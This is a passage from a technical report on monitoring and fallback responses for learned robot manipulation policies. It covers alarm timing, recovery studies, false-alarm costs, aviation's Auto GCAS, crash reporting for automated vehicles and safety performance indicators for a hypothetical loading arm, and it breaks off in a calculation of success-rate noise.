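Suppose the loading arm has a monitor like VLA-FAIL that produces a new score every 0.8 seconds. None of the five studies tested these hazards, so the following estimates are based on how the signals work and on the timings in the earlier examples.

| Hazard | What the monitor might notice | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| Arm strikes worker | Very little, since a worker beside the tray is part of the normal scene | No |
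| Hand caught in gripper | Very little, if the policy takes the glove for a part and closes smoothly | No |
| Part dropped on worker | An unusual grasp before the part slips, or the slip itself | Sometimes before the slip, not after it |
| Badly seated part thrown out | A visibly crooked part, or repeated attempts to seat it | Often, if the machine waits long enough |
| Sharp part swung at face height | An orientation that is absent from the training data | Sometimes |

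For the first hazard, an alarm would come too late even if the monitor detected the danger, because the monitor may have to wait 0.8 seconds for the next observation. The same delay makes the policy itself too slow to detect people.

A part that slips out of the gripper at a height of 0.5 m reaches the table in 0.32 seconds, usually before the monitor computes another score. Only a warning about the grasp itself would help. The monitor could plausibly give one when the part sits crooked between the jaws, but is less likely to when oil has reduced the friction and the grasp looks normal.

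The badly seated part is the best case for a runtime monitor because it is a task failure as well as a hazard. If the machine's door takes three seconds to close, the monitor can compute at least three more scores in that time. A distance score could flag the problem at once, but the smoothed comparison of plans might need more than five seconds. A part half a millimetre out of place may not be visible, so the clamp's sensor and interlock remain the main protection.

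Whether the monitor flags a sharp part held edge up depends on the demonstrations. If operators always held the long end down, this grip may produce unusual features while the part is still near the tray. If they sometimes held the long end up and still loaded the machine, the monitor will probably treat the grip as normal. The rollout also counts as a success, so an alarm would be counted as false.

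Calibration can build this mistake into the threshold. Suppose two of the 50 successful calibration rollouts carried the edge through the space where a worker's face can be. The threshold is the 49th smallest of the 50 scores, so only one score lies above it, and the monitor would raise no alarm on at least one of the two unsafe rollouts. The *SafeVLA-Bench* results suggest that such unsafe successes could be common. Engineers should check calibration rollouts for hazards and remove the unsafe ones, although this does not by itself make the score rise when the same hazard recurs.

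Engineers writing a safety case can't treat the published detection rates as the share of dangerous events that a monitor will catch. If a policy sends the arm towards a worker once in 1,000 hours, FIPER's 91 percent detection rate does not show that the monitor would miss such a movement only once in 11,000 hours, because Römer and colleagues measured that rate on tasks with blocks, a rope and a chair. Seligmann and colleagues state that a deployment around people cannot rely solely on VLA-FAIL's predictions.

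Engineers could train a probe to detect hazards by labelling each rollout according to whether the sharp edge rose above 1.1 m, rather than whether the arm loaded the machine. Hide-and-Seek needs only one label per rollout, so it could use these labels without further annotation. Rollouts like this may be rare in normal operation, but the team could produce them by putting parts in the tray the wrong way round while nobody is in the cell. The team should keep some of them out of training to measure how often the probe misses a raised edge and how much warning it gives.

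## What the robot should do after an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on what the robot is holding and where people are, and a failure score doesn't include that information. Suppose the probe for raised edges correctly triggers an alarm just as a sharp part reaches the height of the worker's face. If the arm stops there, the edge stays in front of the worker, who may not have seen it. Lowering the part towards the tray would be safer, unless the worker's hands are in the tray.

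### When stopping causes harm

An arm bolted to the floor can usually stop where it is, but it may drop or spill what it is carrying. Hard braking can make the loading arm drop a 2 kg part, as the friction example showed. Liquids limit braking even more. When a mug decelerates at a rate a, the liquid's surface tilts by an angle whose tangent is a/g. A mug 8 cm wide, filled to 1 cm below the rim, spills above about 2.5 m/s², even without sloshing. At that rate, an arm moving at 1 m/s needs 20 cm to stop. Braking at 10 m/s² would stop it in 5 cm but throw hot coffee forwards, possibly at the person the stop was meant to protect.

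If the gripper has closed on a hand, stopping the robot keeps the hand trapped, and motors that hold their position may keep squeezing. The gripper has to open in that case, but if it opens while it is holding a part, it could drop the part on someone's foot.

Machine-safety standards mostly assume that a machine without power is safe, but a walking robot without power falls over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Their team at Siemens built a cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid carries a small cube between two stations. If someone crosses a light curtain, a safety controller sends the robot a stop command by radio.

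In the conventional design used for comparison, two switches cut the motor power after an alarm, with about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid instead has to keep balancing under its own control software, and the comparison has no failure rate for that software. The robot also can't freeze with one foot in the air, and braking too hard can make it fall.

The mechanical stop took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, and the whole response takes about 1.1 seconds in the worst case. When the team deliberately interrupted communication, the robot took up to 1.3 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.1 m in that time, not counting reach or the robot's own steps. The robot stayed upright in all 12 of these trials, which is consistent with a fall rate of up to 22 percent.

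Whether a humanoid can stop safely depends on its state when the stop command arrives. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulate a stop from many moments of a task and train a network to predict which stops will succeed. The robot can then stop before it reaches a state from which stopping would fail. Their stopping pose has both feet on the ground and both arms raised beside the body, so a robot carrying a hot pan would need a different one.

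Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) also plan for stops that won't work in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*. Their learned stopping policy brought a simulated G1 humanoid to a standstill from 96.4 percent of 179,650 starting states, taken from recordings of human movement. Two networks estimate whether a stop is feasible, and unless both estimates are favourable, the joints switch to damping, so they resist motion as the robot falls.

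The rule approved 3.89 percent of the stops that would fail, and 99.78 percent of its approvals were correct. If both figures refer to the same starting states, the rule also made the robot fall in about a third of the cases where it could have stopped. A damped fall may prevent damage to the robot, but it could still hurt anyone standing nearby.

### Six possible responses

For the loading arm, the main options might look like this. The times are illustrative and build on the earlier examples.

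| Response | When it helps | How it can cause harm | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The arm is moving towards someone. | It keeps a hand trapped or an edge at face height. | 0.5 s to come to rest |
| Release | The gripper has closed on a hand. | It drops a part on someone. | 0.2 s to open, plus 0.3 s for a part to fall 0.5 m |
| Retract | The gripper is pressing against something. | It drags a caught sleeve or hits someone behind it. | 1.5 s to back away 0.3 m at 0.2 m/s |
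| Retry | The part is still in the tray, undamaged. | The arm returns while a worker is reaching in. | 30 s for a full cycle |
| Backup policy | Another policy copes better with the situation. | Both policies make the same mistake. | Up to 0.8 s for a new plan, then several seconds to recover |
| Remote operator | The robot can wait safely. | The operator misreads the scene or responds too late. | 10 s or more before any recovery starts |

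Simple measurements can help the robot choose between these. For example, a fixed rule could open the jaws if they meet resistance at a width that matches none of the eight listed parts. A force sensor can show whether the gripper still holds a load, and the scanner can show whether anyone is nearby. Engineers can test such rules separately from the policy.

Retrying can be risky because the policy may not react to the failure of its first attempt. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grasp a bowl and then moved its empty gripper along the planned path to the plate. The cause of the failure may also still be present on the next attempt.

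*Recova* (2026) sets sensible limits on recovery with real robots. The recovery policy has a fixed time limit, and the robot returns to its home pose before a new attempt. After two interventions in a row, a person demonstrates the whole next attempt so that the robot doesn't keep repeating the same failure.

The robot can also hand control to a more capable policy. In a confirmatory test with 700 episodes, *AEGIS* (2026) recovered 10.1 percent of the episodes that the weaker policy failed on its own. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) has π0.5 call GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, when a learned predictor indicates trouble. The combination completed 97.5 percent of 200 simulated episodes. On three of the task suites, Astra controlled only 5.49 percent of the steps.

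These figures measure task success. A stronger learned policy can help with a missed grasp once separate safety functions have dealt with the danger to people. It does not qualify as a trusted backup for run-time assurance, because its movements near a person are no easier to verify than the original policy's.

### How often recovery is still possible

Even a suitable response is useless if the failure is already irreversible. In simulation, researchers can test whether a failure is still reversible by saving the state of the robot and scene, then restarting from that moment with different responses. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this with two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

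They ran 1,562 ordinary rollouts, of which 262 failed. They restarted from 10,083 saved moments, which produced 128,340 alternative continuations. In some, the policy continued with small random disturbances to its actions. In the others, the arm froze, lowered and released anything it was holding, and retracted before the policy resumed. This scripted manoeuvre took 20 or 30 time steps.

The team counted a failure as recoverable if the chance of success was at least 50 percent from any of its saved moments, using a deliberately cautious estimate:

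| Policy and conditions | Failures | Recoverable by carrying on | Recoverable with the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, varied scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, varied scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate added noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, strong added noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

For OpenVLA-OFT in varied scenes, at least one of the two responses could recover 34 of the 66 failures. With added noise, the manoeuvre did worse than carrying on. One likely reason is that it used up part of the 220-step time limit in cases where the policy could have recovered by itself. A company therefore can't assume that the same recovery will suit every policy.

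Recovery also became impossible early. For OpenVLA-OFT in varied scenes, the last recoverable moment came at a median of step 44 when the policy carried on, and step 64 with the manoeuvre. One simple monitor, which counts how long the gripper has gone without moving more than 1 cm between policy runs, raised its alarm only at step 133 on average.

When the robot carried on after an alarm, every monitor in the study was late in more than half of the failures where the team could compare the times. Alarms at random moments were also late in about 73 percent of recoverable failures with OpenVLA-OFT. Much of the lateness therefore comes from how soon these failures become irreversible, so a monitor's alarms count as well timed only if they are late less often than random ones.

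Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the threshold of a monitor modelled on SAFE for a 5 percent false alarm rate on validation data, but the rate averaged 26.5 percent on tasks held out from training and validation. The monitor still ranked failures well, so the main problem was that its threshold did not transfer to new tasks.

All 262 failures in the study were timeouts at step 220. A score that counts only elapsed time can separate them perfectly from successful rollouts, which inflates ordinary detection scores. On a real robot, a failure can also be a dropped part or a broken clamp, which might leave less time to respond and make recovery more expensive.

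### What a false alarm costs

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when acting on alarms is worthwhile. In their basic model, every alarm ends the rollout, someone resets the scene, and the robot tries again. A correct alarm saves the time left in a failing rollout, while a false alarm adds the time for a reset and another attempt, minus the time left in the rollout it interrupted.

The savings and costs balance when the false-alarm rate is

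f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d·c·(T − t) / [1 + c·(t₀ − T₀) + C]

For OpenVLA-OFT in varied scenes, using the monitor that checks for gripper movement, the values are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of rollouts that fail | 0.1372 |
| d | Detection rate | 0.879 |
| c | Cost of one time step, in resets | 0.1 / 97 = 0.00103 |
| T | Length of a failed rollout | 220 steps |
| t | Average alarm time in failed rollouts | Step 133 |
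| t₀ | Average time of a false alarm | Step 61.9 |
| T₀ | Average natural length of the successful rollouts it interrupts | 116 steps |
| C | Average cost of completing a task without acting on alarms | 0.2972 resets |

The value of c means that a typical successful rollout of 97 steps costs a tenth as much as a reset. Detecting a failure saves 87 steps, or 0.090 resets. Since the monitor detects 87.9 percent of failures, the average saving per failure is 0.079 resets. A false alarm costs 1 − 0.056 + 0.297 = 1.241 resets. Therefore

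f* = (0.1372 / 0.8628) × 0.0788 / 1.241 = 0.0101

The alarms would save time overall only if the false-alarm rate were below 1.01 percent, but the observed rate was 7.25 percent. In 1,000 rollouts, they would save the time of about 11 resets and waste the time of about 78. Even a detector that recognised every failing rollout at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.8 to 3.3 percent.

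Replacing the full reset with the scripted manoeuvre reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but in the varied scenes no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. Alarms are more valuable when failures are common, because the odds of failure, p/(1 − p), are higher. With the weakened policies, the monitor modelled on SAFE reduced costs in three of six evaluations.

This calculation counts only lost time and resets, so a factory could use it to decide whether a monitor improves throughput, but not whether to switch off a monitor that protects people.

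### Adding the cost of an injury

The same formula can include injuries. Let x be the average harm from injuries in a failed rollout, measured in resets, and let r be the share of detected failures in which the response prevents that harm. Each detected failure then saves the equivalent of an extra r·x resets on average.

The cost of completing a task also rises, by x·p/(1 − p), because every new attempt can fail and hurt someone. The affordable false-alarm rate becomes

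f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d·[c·(T − t) + r·x] / [1 + c·(t₀ − T₀) + C + x·p/(1 − p)]

Suppose one failure in 1,000 injures someone, and the company values preventing that injury at 10,000 resets. Then x is 10. With the other values unchanged, the formula gives:

| Average injury cost per failure, x | No injuries prevented (r = 0) | Half prevented (r = 0.5) | All prevented (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 resets | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
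| 1 reset | 0.9% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| 10 resets | 0.4% | 25% | 50% |

If the robot's response to an alarm prevents half of the injuries, the observed false-alarm rate of 7.25 percent is acceptable once x, the harm from an injury, exceeds about 1.3 resets. If alarms always come too late to prevent injuries, greater harm per injury *lowers* the acceptable rate, because each false alarm leads to another risky attempt.

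This extension still assumes that injuries happen only in failed rollouts and that resetting the scene is safe. Neither assumption holds for the loading arm. It can load a part successfully while swinging a sharp edge past the worker's face, and someone who reaches into the cell to reset the scene may be in more danger than before.

Putting a price on injury helps engineers compare responses, but it doesn't make the remaining injuries acceptable. Engineers should first set a limit on the risk of harm in the safety case. They can then use the costs to choose among the responses that stay below it.

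### Minimal risk conditions on the road

In automated driving, a fallback manoeuvre is meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a state with limited and acceptable remaining risk. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car that pulls over after a fault. Stopping in a traffic lane might be more dangerous than driving slowly to a safer place.

The manoeuvre that follows an alarm can also make things worse. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. According to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, the car's perception software misclassified the situation, and its planner began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is reasonable after many faults, but it was dangerous with a person in contact with the car.

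An arm that automatically retracts after a collision could drag a worker whose sleeve has caught on the gripper. The force limit and the separation monitor therefore have to stay active during the fallback. If the force rises as the arm backs away, the arm should stop pulling. The test programme should include a dummy with a caught sleeve as well as one that stands clear.

Manipulation also has no general equivalent of a car pulling over to the roadside. With an empty gripper, the loading arm can usually stop anywhere. When it carries a part over the table, it should brake gently and keep its grip. If the part is already in the clamp, the arm may be safest staying there while the interlock keeps the machine off. Engineers have to define a safe end state for each stage of the task and check that the robot can reach it. Ding and colleagues note that an interruption during manipulation may leave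 the workpiece in an indeterminate state, so a check is also needed before restarting.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

One of the best-documented automatic fallbacks is the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It is a form of run-time assurance in which the untrusted controller is usually the human pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

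*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force's collision avoidance system is designed to act late. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists its design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Frequent unnecessary pull-ups could lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them without protection.

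To find out how long the system should wait before acting, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. The designers could then work out how much time remained before even the hardest possible pull-up would fail to clear the ground. They called this interval the "nuisance budget".

Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) explain in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* that the recovery has to use the strongest command allowed, and that the aircraft should come as close to the ground as its safety buffer permits. A gentle early pull-up would interrupt low flying that the pilot had under control.

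The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 ground collisions. Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design target based on past accidents, so it is not a success rate measured in service.

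Work has also begun on automatic ground collision avoidance for light aircraft. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports that an experimental version caused few nuisance activations in 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours. That is far too little flight time to measure how often rare, dangerous activations occur.

#### Why pilots could trust the recovery

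Auto GCAS deals with one hazard, collision with the ground, which engineers can calculate. The system gets the terrain from a digital map and the aircraft's motion from its instruments, and engineers know how the aircraft responds to a hard pull-up. Pilots were already trained to recover this way, and two converging arrows on their display show when the system is about to act. After the recovery, the system returns control to them. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), Auto GCAS contains no machine learning.

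The loading arm's closest equivalent is speed and separation monitoring. At 1 m/s, the arm needs 0.3 m to stop. If workers become uncomfortable once it comes within 0.5 m of the limit, there are 0.2 seconds in which triggering a stop is neither a nuisance nor too late. A scanner and a safety controller can act in that time, but a monitor that produces a score every 0.8 seconds is too slow.

The pull-up also works in most situations where it is needed, but the loading arm has no single recovery that suits a trapped hand, a slipping part and a raised edge. Waiting until the last moment is harder to justify when the person at risk is a worker, who has not chosen the risk and may move unexpectedly. For an arm beside people, preventing injury has to rank above avoiding interruptions, even though frequent interruptions will tempt staff to bypass the system.

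### Handing over to a person

The 2016 F-16 recovery also shows how little an attentive person can do in an emergency. An instructor was watching the dive from another aircraft and told the student to recover as the student's aircraft passed 12,500 feet. The instructor was making his third call when the student's aircraft was at about 9,000 feet, roughly four seconds later based on the average rate of descent. The student was unconscious, and the instructor could not control the student's aircraft.

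A remote operator can control the robot but may be watching another one when the alarm comes. The operator has to switch cameras, work out what has happened and choose a response. If this takes five seconds, an arm that keeps moving at 0.25 m/s travels 1.25 m. The robot therefore has to reach a safe state by itself before it requests help. Remote operation is suitable for recovering from a jammed part or a missed grasp, but it is too slow to stop an arm that is about to hit someone.

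False alarms take up the operator's time and attention. Lyons and colleagues cite research showing that false alarms reduce people's trust in automation, and test pilots trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided them. An operator who has dismissed thirty false alarms in the last hour may well dismiss the next alarm without looking closely.

False alarms also limit how many robots one person can cover. At 120 cycles an hour, a robot with a 5 percent false-alarm rate makes about six unnecessary calls to the operator an hour. If each call takes 30 seconds, they take three minutes, so one person could handle at most 20 robots. At the 26.5 percent rate seen in RESCUE, the calls take almost 16 minutes an hour per robot, and the limit is three robots. Both limits assume that the operator never rests and that calls never overlap.

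Calls will overlap, though. If Ultra's 96.4 percent autonomy means that a person controlled its packing robot 3.6 percent of the time, and robots need help independently of one another, the chance that at least one other robot already needs help when a new call comes in is

1 − 0.964^(n − 1)

where n is the number of robots per operator:

| Robots per operator | Chance that another robot already needs help |
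|---|---|
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 50% |

The real figures could be much worse, because robots that share a policy and a supplier can fail together. A delivery of oily parts might cause ten arms to call within the same minute. A network fault could cut them all off at once.

The number of robots per operator should depend on how long each robot can wait safely. An arm that has stopped while holding a cold metal part above an empty table can wait several minutes. One holding a hot pan may need help much sooner, and one that has trapped a worker's hand can't wait at all. In that case, the cell needs an automatic release or a control that the worker can reach with their free hand.

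## Tracking safety in service and after software updates

Each protective stop and call to a remote operator is also evidence about the safety case. Suppose the loading arm's designers assumed a worker would reach into the cell once a day to clear a jam. If the log shows six jams a day, the worker's hands are near the arm six times as often as the risk estimate assumed. Engineers can correct this before anyone gets hurt, but only if someone compares the number of jams with the assumption. Engineers also have to decide how much of the old record still applies after they retrain the policy.

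### How aviation collects safety data

Airliners carry crash-protected recorders that investigators rely on after an accident. The flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, airspeed and control positions, and the cockpit voice recorder keeps the crew's conversation.

Airlines also study flights on which nothing went wrong. In *flight-data monitoring*, software compares data from routine flights with set limits. It might flag every approach on which the aircraft descends faster than 1,000 feet a minute while less than 1,000 feet above the ground. A gust of wind may explain a single flagged approach. But if 4 percent of approaches to one runway exceed the limit, compared with 1 percent elsewhere, the airline can look for a cause, such as an arrival route that keeps aircraft too high for too long. International standards require such a programme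 for airliners above 27 tonnes, but it is voluntary in the United States.

The loading arm could use the same method. Its computer already has the joint positions and motor currents for every cycle. Software could use them to flag and count each cycle in which the gripper pressed too hard or a part moved in the jaws, even if the part ended up in the clamp.

Measurements show how often something happens but not always why, so aviation also collects reports from people. Some reports are compulsory. In the European Union, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers must report listed events, such as an engine failure or a near-collision, within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the authority.

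Other reporting systems are voluntary and confidential. NASA has run the *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (ASRS) for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, since 1976. A pilot who misread a confusing chart and flew at the wrong altitude can describe what happened, and NASA removes the pilot's name before sharing the report. If the pilot files within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. The program excludes accidents and crimes. The number of reports can't serve as an accident rate, because it also depends on how many people choose to report.

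A factory could learn a lot from a similar arrangement. The worker beside the tray knows when the arm swings uncomfortably close, but may also have propped open a guard that day to save time, and few people would admit that to an employer who could fire them.

An independent agency investigates aviation accidents. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't certify aircraft or fine airlines, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as the manufacturer. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The board can't order changes, so it publishes recommendations.

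### Safety performance indicators and crash reports for cars

*UL 4600* calls for developers to monitor their safety case in service with *safety performance indicators* (SPIs). An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold that shows whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. For example, if a robotaxi company claims that its cars detect pedestrians early enough to stop, a suitable SPI is the share of pedestrians whom the car first detects inside its stopping distance. A late detection counts even if the pedestrian stayed on the pavement.

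If the share exceeds its threshold, the claim is false as written. The company then has to fix the car or change the argument, even if the crash record is good. SPIs can only track claims that somebody thought to make, so engineers also need to investigate surprising events that no indicator covers.

American companies must also report crashes to the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order dates from 2021, and the current version took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to named manufacturers and operators of automated driving systems and of Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a crash because the system switched off just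 before impact.

The details are in NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency's case for extending the order:

| Type of crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report | Report | Five days after learning of it |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report | No report | Five days |
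| Other property damage that is likely to exceed $1,000, or where the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something | Report | No report | 15th of the following month |

Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA says they had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet this deadline, although its own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash. Consumer Reports, the American consumer group, criticised the new version for not addressing under-reporting and for no longer requiring reports of Level 2 crashes when the only reporting trigger is that a vehicle was towed.

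The reports are still far more useful than what NHTSA had before. Its ordinary early-warning reports arrive quarterly, cover deaths and injuries only when someone alleges a defect, and don't identify vehicles with automated driving.

The main weakness is that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so turning NHTSA's published crash counts into crash rates requires data from elsewhere. A company whose cars send back detailed data may also report more crashes than one that depends on customers to call. Companies can ask the agency to keep confidential three items that an outsider would want when checking a safety case: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the description of the crash.

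The federal strategy of September 2026 keeps the duty to report in force, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA also plans a rule on assessing automated driving. According to the regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website, this work includes identifying metrics to predict and track safety outcomes.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes mileage, which the federal data lack. It reports that its cars had driven about 271 million miles with no human driver in five areas by the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

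Waymo multiplies the miles it drove in each area by the crash rate of human drivers there, then adds up the results. The total is the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo compares this total with the number of crashes its own vehicles had, regardless of who was at fault. The table combines results from Waymo's data page and its summary of the same update. The last two columns are approximate and calculated from the other figures.

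| Outcome | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |

Chance alone can't explain the gap, even though three crashes is a small number. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be 85 percent fewer than 58. A comparison based on deaths alone would still be very uncertain, because at the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over this distance.

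Whether a robotaxi company appears safer than human drivers can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles in a city's suburbs and four in its centre, and three quarters of all driving is in the suburbs. The city average is then 1.75. A robotaxi company that drives only in the centre and has two injury crashes per million miles looks worse than the average driver, although its rate is half that of the drivers around it. Waymo's data include a "dynamic" benchmark, which adjusts for where in each area its cars drive.

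Waymo's downloadable files list miles by location and each crash with its federal identifier (Waymo, 2025). Outsiders can check the crashes against NHTSA's records, but the mileage comes from Waymo alone. The release notes also mark the June 2025 change in the federal order. Without such a note, a reader could mistake a drop in reportable minor crashes for an improvement in driving.

Analysts object to the comparison because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). In an earlier edition, with data to December 2025, Waymo described its benchmarks as crash rates for surface streets, which excludes freeways. The research behind the figures has been peer reviewed, but Waymo still carries out the comparison itself.

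Crash statistics can also miss dangerous behaviour. Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). A car can do any of these things many times without a crash. An SPI that counted missed stops for school buses could have revealed that problem after the first few, whereas the injury rate might never have revealed it.

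### Public records of harm from robots

Robots have no equivalent of NHTSA's order. In the United States, employers must report a work-related death to the workplace-safety agency OSHA within eight hours, and a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. They don't have to report near misses, and the reports rarely make clear how a robot's controller generated the movement that hurt someone.

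Private registries collect such cases. A typical entry is The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, about an accident in February 2019. A worker troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed its interlocked door. A robot arm then struck the worker, who needed hospital treatment. The entry relies on a single OSHA document, gives no operating hours, and does not mention a learned policy.

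The case is still useful for hazard analysis. An interlock that confirms only that a door is shut can't rule out a person inside. The loading arm's interlock confirms that the cutting machine's door is shut and the part is seated, so its designers should check whether a worker could fit behind the door.

Weave, Ultra, Figure and Agility mainly publish productivity figures. Neither these figures nor the workplace reports and registry entries give injuries or near misses per operating hour for a learned manipulation policy, so outsiders can't calculate a rate of harm from them.

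A useful record would need only four numbers for each software version: hours with a person within reach, protective stops, contacts above a stated force, and injuries. Twelve contacts in 40,000 such hours, for example, is a rate of three per 10,000 hours. Hours behind a barrier belong in a separate row, because including them would lower the rate without making anyone safer.

#### Humanoid mishaps and the Figure lawsuit

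Some widely shared humanoid incidents from 2026 are poor evidence about manipulation. The Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably at a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. It does not identify what controlled either robot, which could have been a fixed dance routine, a remote operator or a learned whole-body controller. Neither robot was reported to be handling objects under a learned policy. Humanoid makers told the newspaper that they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by one of these robots, but that statement can't support an injury rate without operating hours and a duty to report.

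In an earlier event, a Unitree H1 humanoid lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* cites reports of a malfunction, and its account does not mention a manipulation policy either.

The same paper describes a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at Figure. He alleges that the company's humanoids could produce impact forces more than double those needed to fracture an adult skull. Figure disputes his claims. The allegation does not describe an injury, and the paper's account of it does not involve a manipulation policy.

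If the allegation is correct, the hazard exists whichever software moves the arm. Force is proportional to speed in the idealised collision formula given earlier, so halving the speed would reduce a force of twice the fracture level to the fracture level itself. A safe speed limit would have to be much lower still, and a cap outside the policy could enforce it.

### Three indicators for the loading arm

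The loading arm's safety case needs SPIs that can change before someone gets hurt. Here are three, with invented thresholds:

| Claim | SPI | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety controller stops the arm in time. | Time from detecting a person to standstill, for every protective stop | Any stop longer than 0.5 seconds | Take the arm out of service and check the brakes and scanner |
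| A sharp edge enters the space where the worker's face can be at most once in 10,000 cycles. | Cycles in which a light beam detects an edge above 1.1 m | Four or more in 10,000 cycles | Stop loading long parts and examine how the policy grips them |
| A dropped part lands away from the worker. | Parts that fall outside the table's rim | Any such part | Stop the cell, move the gripper's limits inwards and repeat the drop tests |

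The stopping time comes directly from the separation calculation. Brakes wear gradually, so engineers can also plot the stopping times and service the arm as they approach 0.5 seconds.

The claim about sharp edges now includes a rate, because a learned policy can't support the original claim that no edge ever enters the space. The safety case would have to justify the rate, for example by showing how rarely a face is there. The threshold is four events in a block of 10,000 cycles, rather than one, because rare events cluster by chance. If the true rate is exactly one in 10,000 cycles, about 2 percent of blocks contain four or more events. If the rate rises fivefold, 73 percent do. At 120 cycles an hour, each block takes about 83 hours.

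A single dropped part that ends up outside the rim is enough to contradict the claim. Parts that stay inside the rim don't contradict it, but engineers should record where they land. If they land closer to the edge each month, the claim may soon fail.

The sensors for these indicators should not depend on the policy's cameras, because glare that hides an edge from the policy would also hide it from the count. Staff also need to test the sensors, since a count of zero could mean either that no edge rose too high or that someone knocked the light beam out of line. Staff could tell the two apart by holding a marked part in the beam once a week.

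### Noise in a 100-cycle success rate

Many companies already track their robots' success rate, so it would be convenient to use a drop in it as a safety alarm. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim recommends such a rule, with a warning when the success rate over the last 100 cycles declines by 5 percent and a critical alert at 10 percent. The software groups the cycles by task configuration so that a switch to a harder part does not look like a decline. Kim does not report how often the rule would raise false alarms.

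That is easy to calculate if cycles are independent. Suppose the arm's normal success rate is 95 percent. Whether the decline is in percentage points or relative to the normal rate, the warning then starts at 90 successes and the critical alert at 85. The chance of k failures in 100 cycles with failure rate q is

P(k) = C(100, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cycles fail. Adding this up for ten or more failures, or 15 or more, gives:

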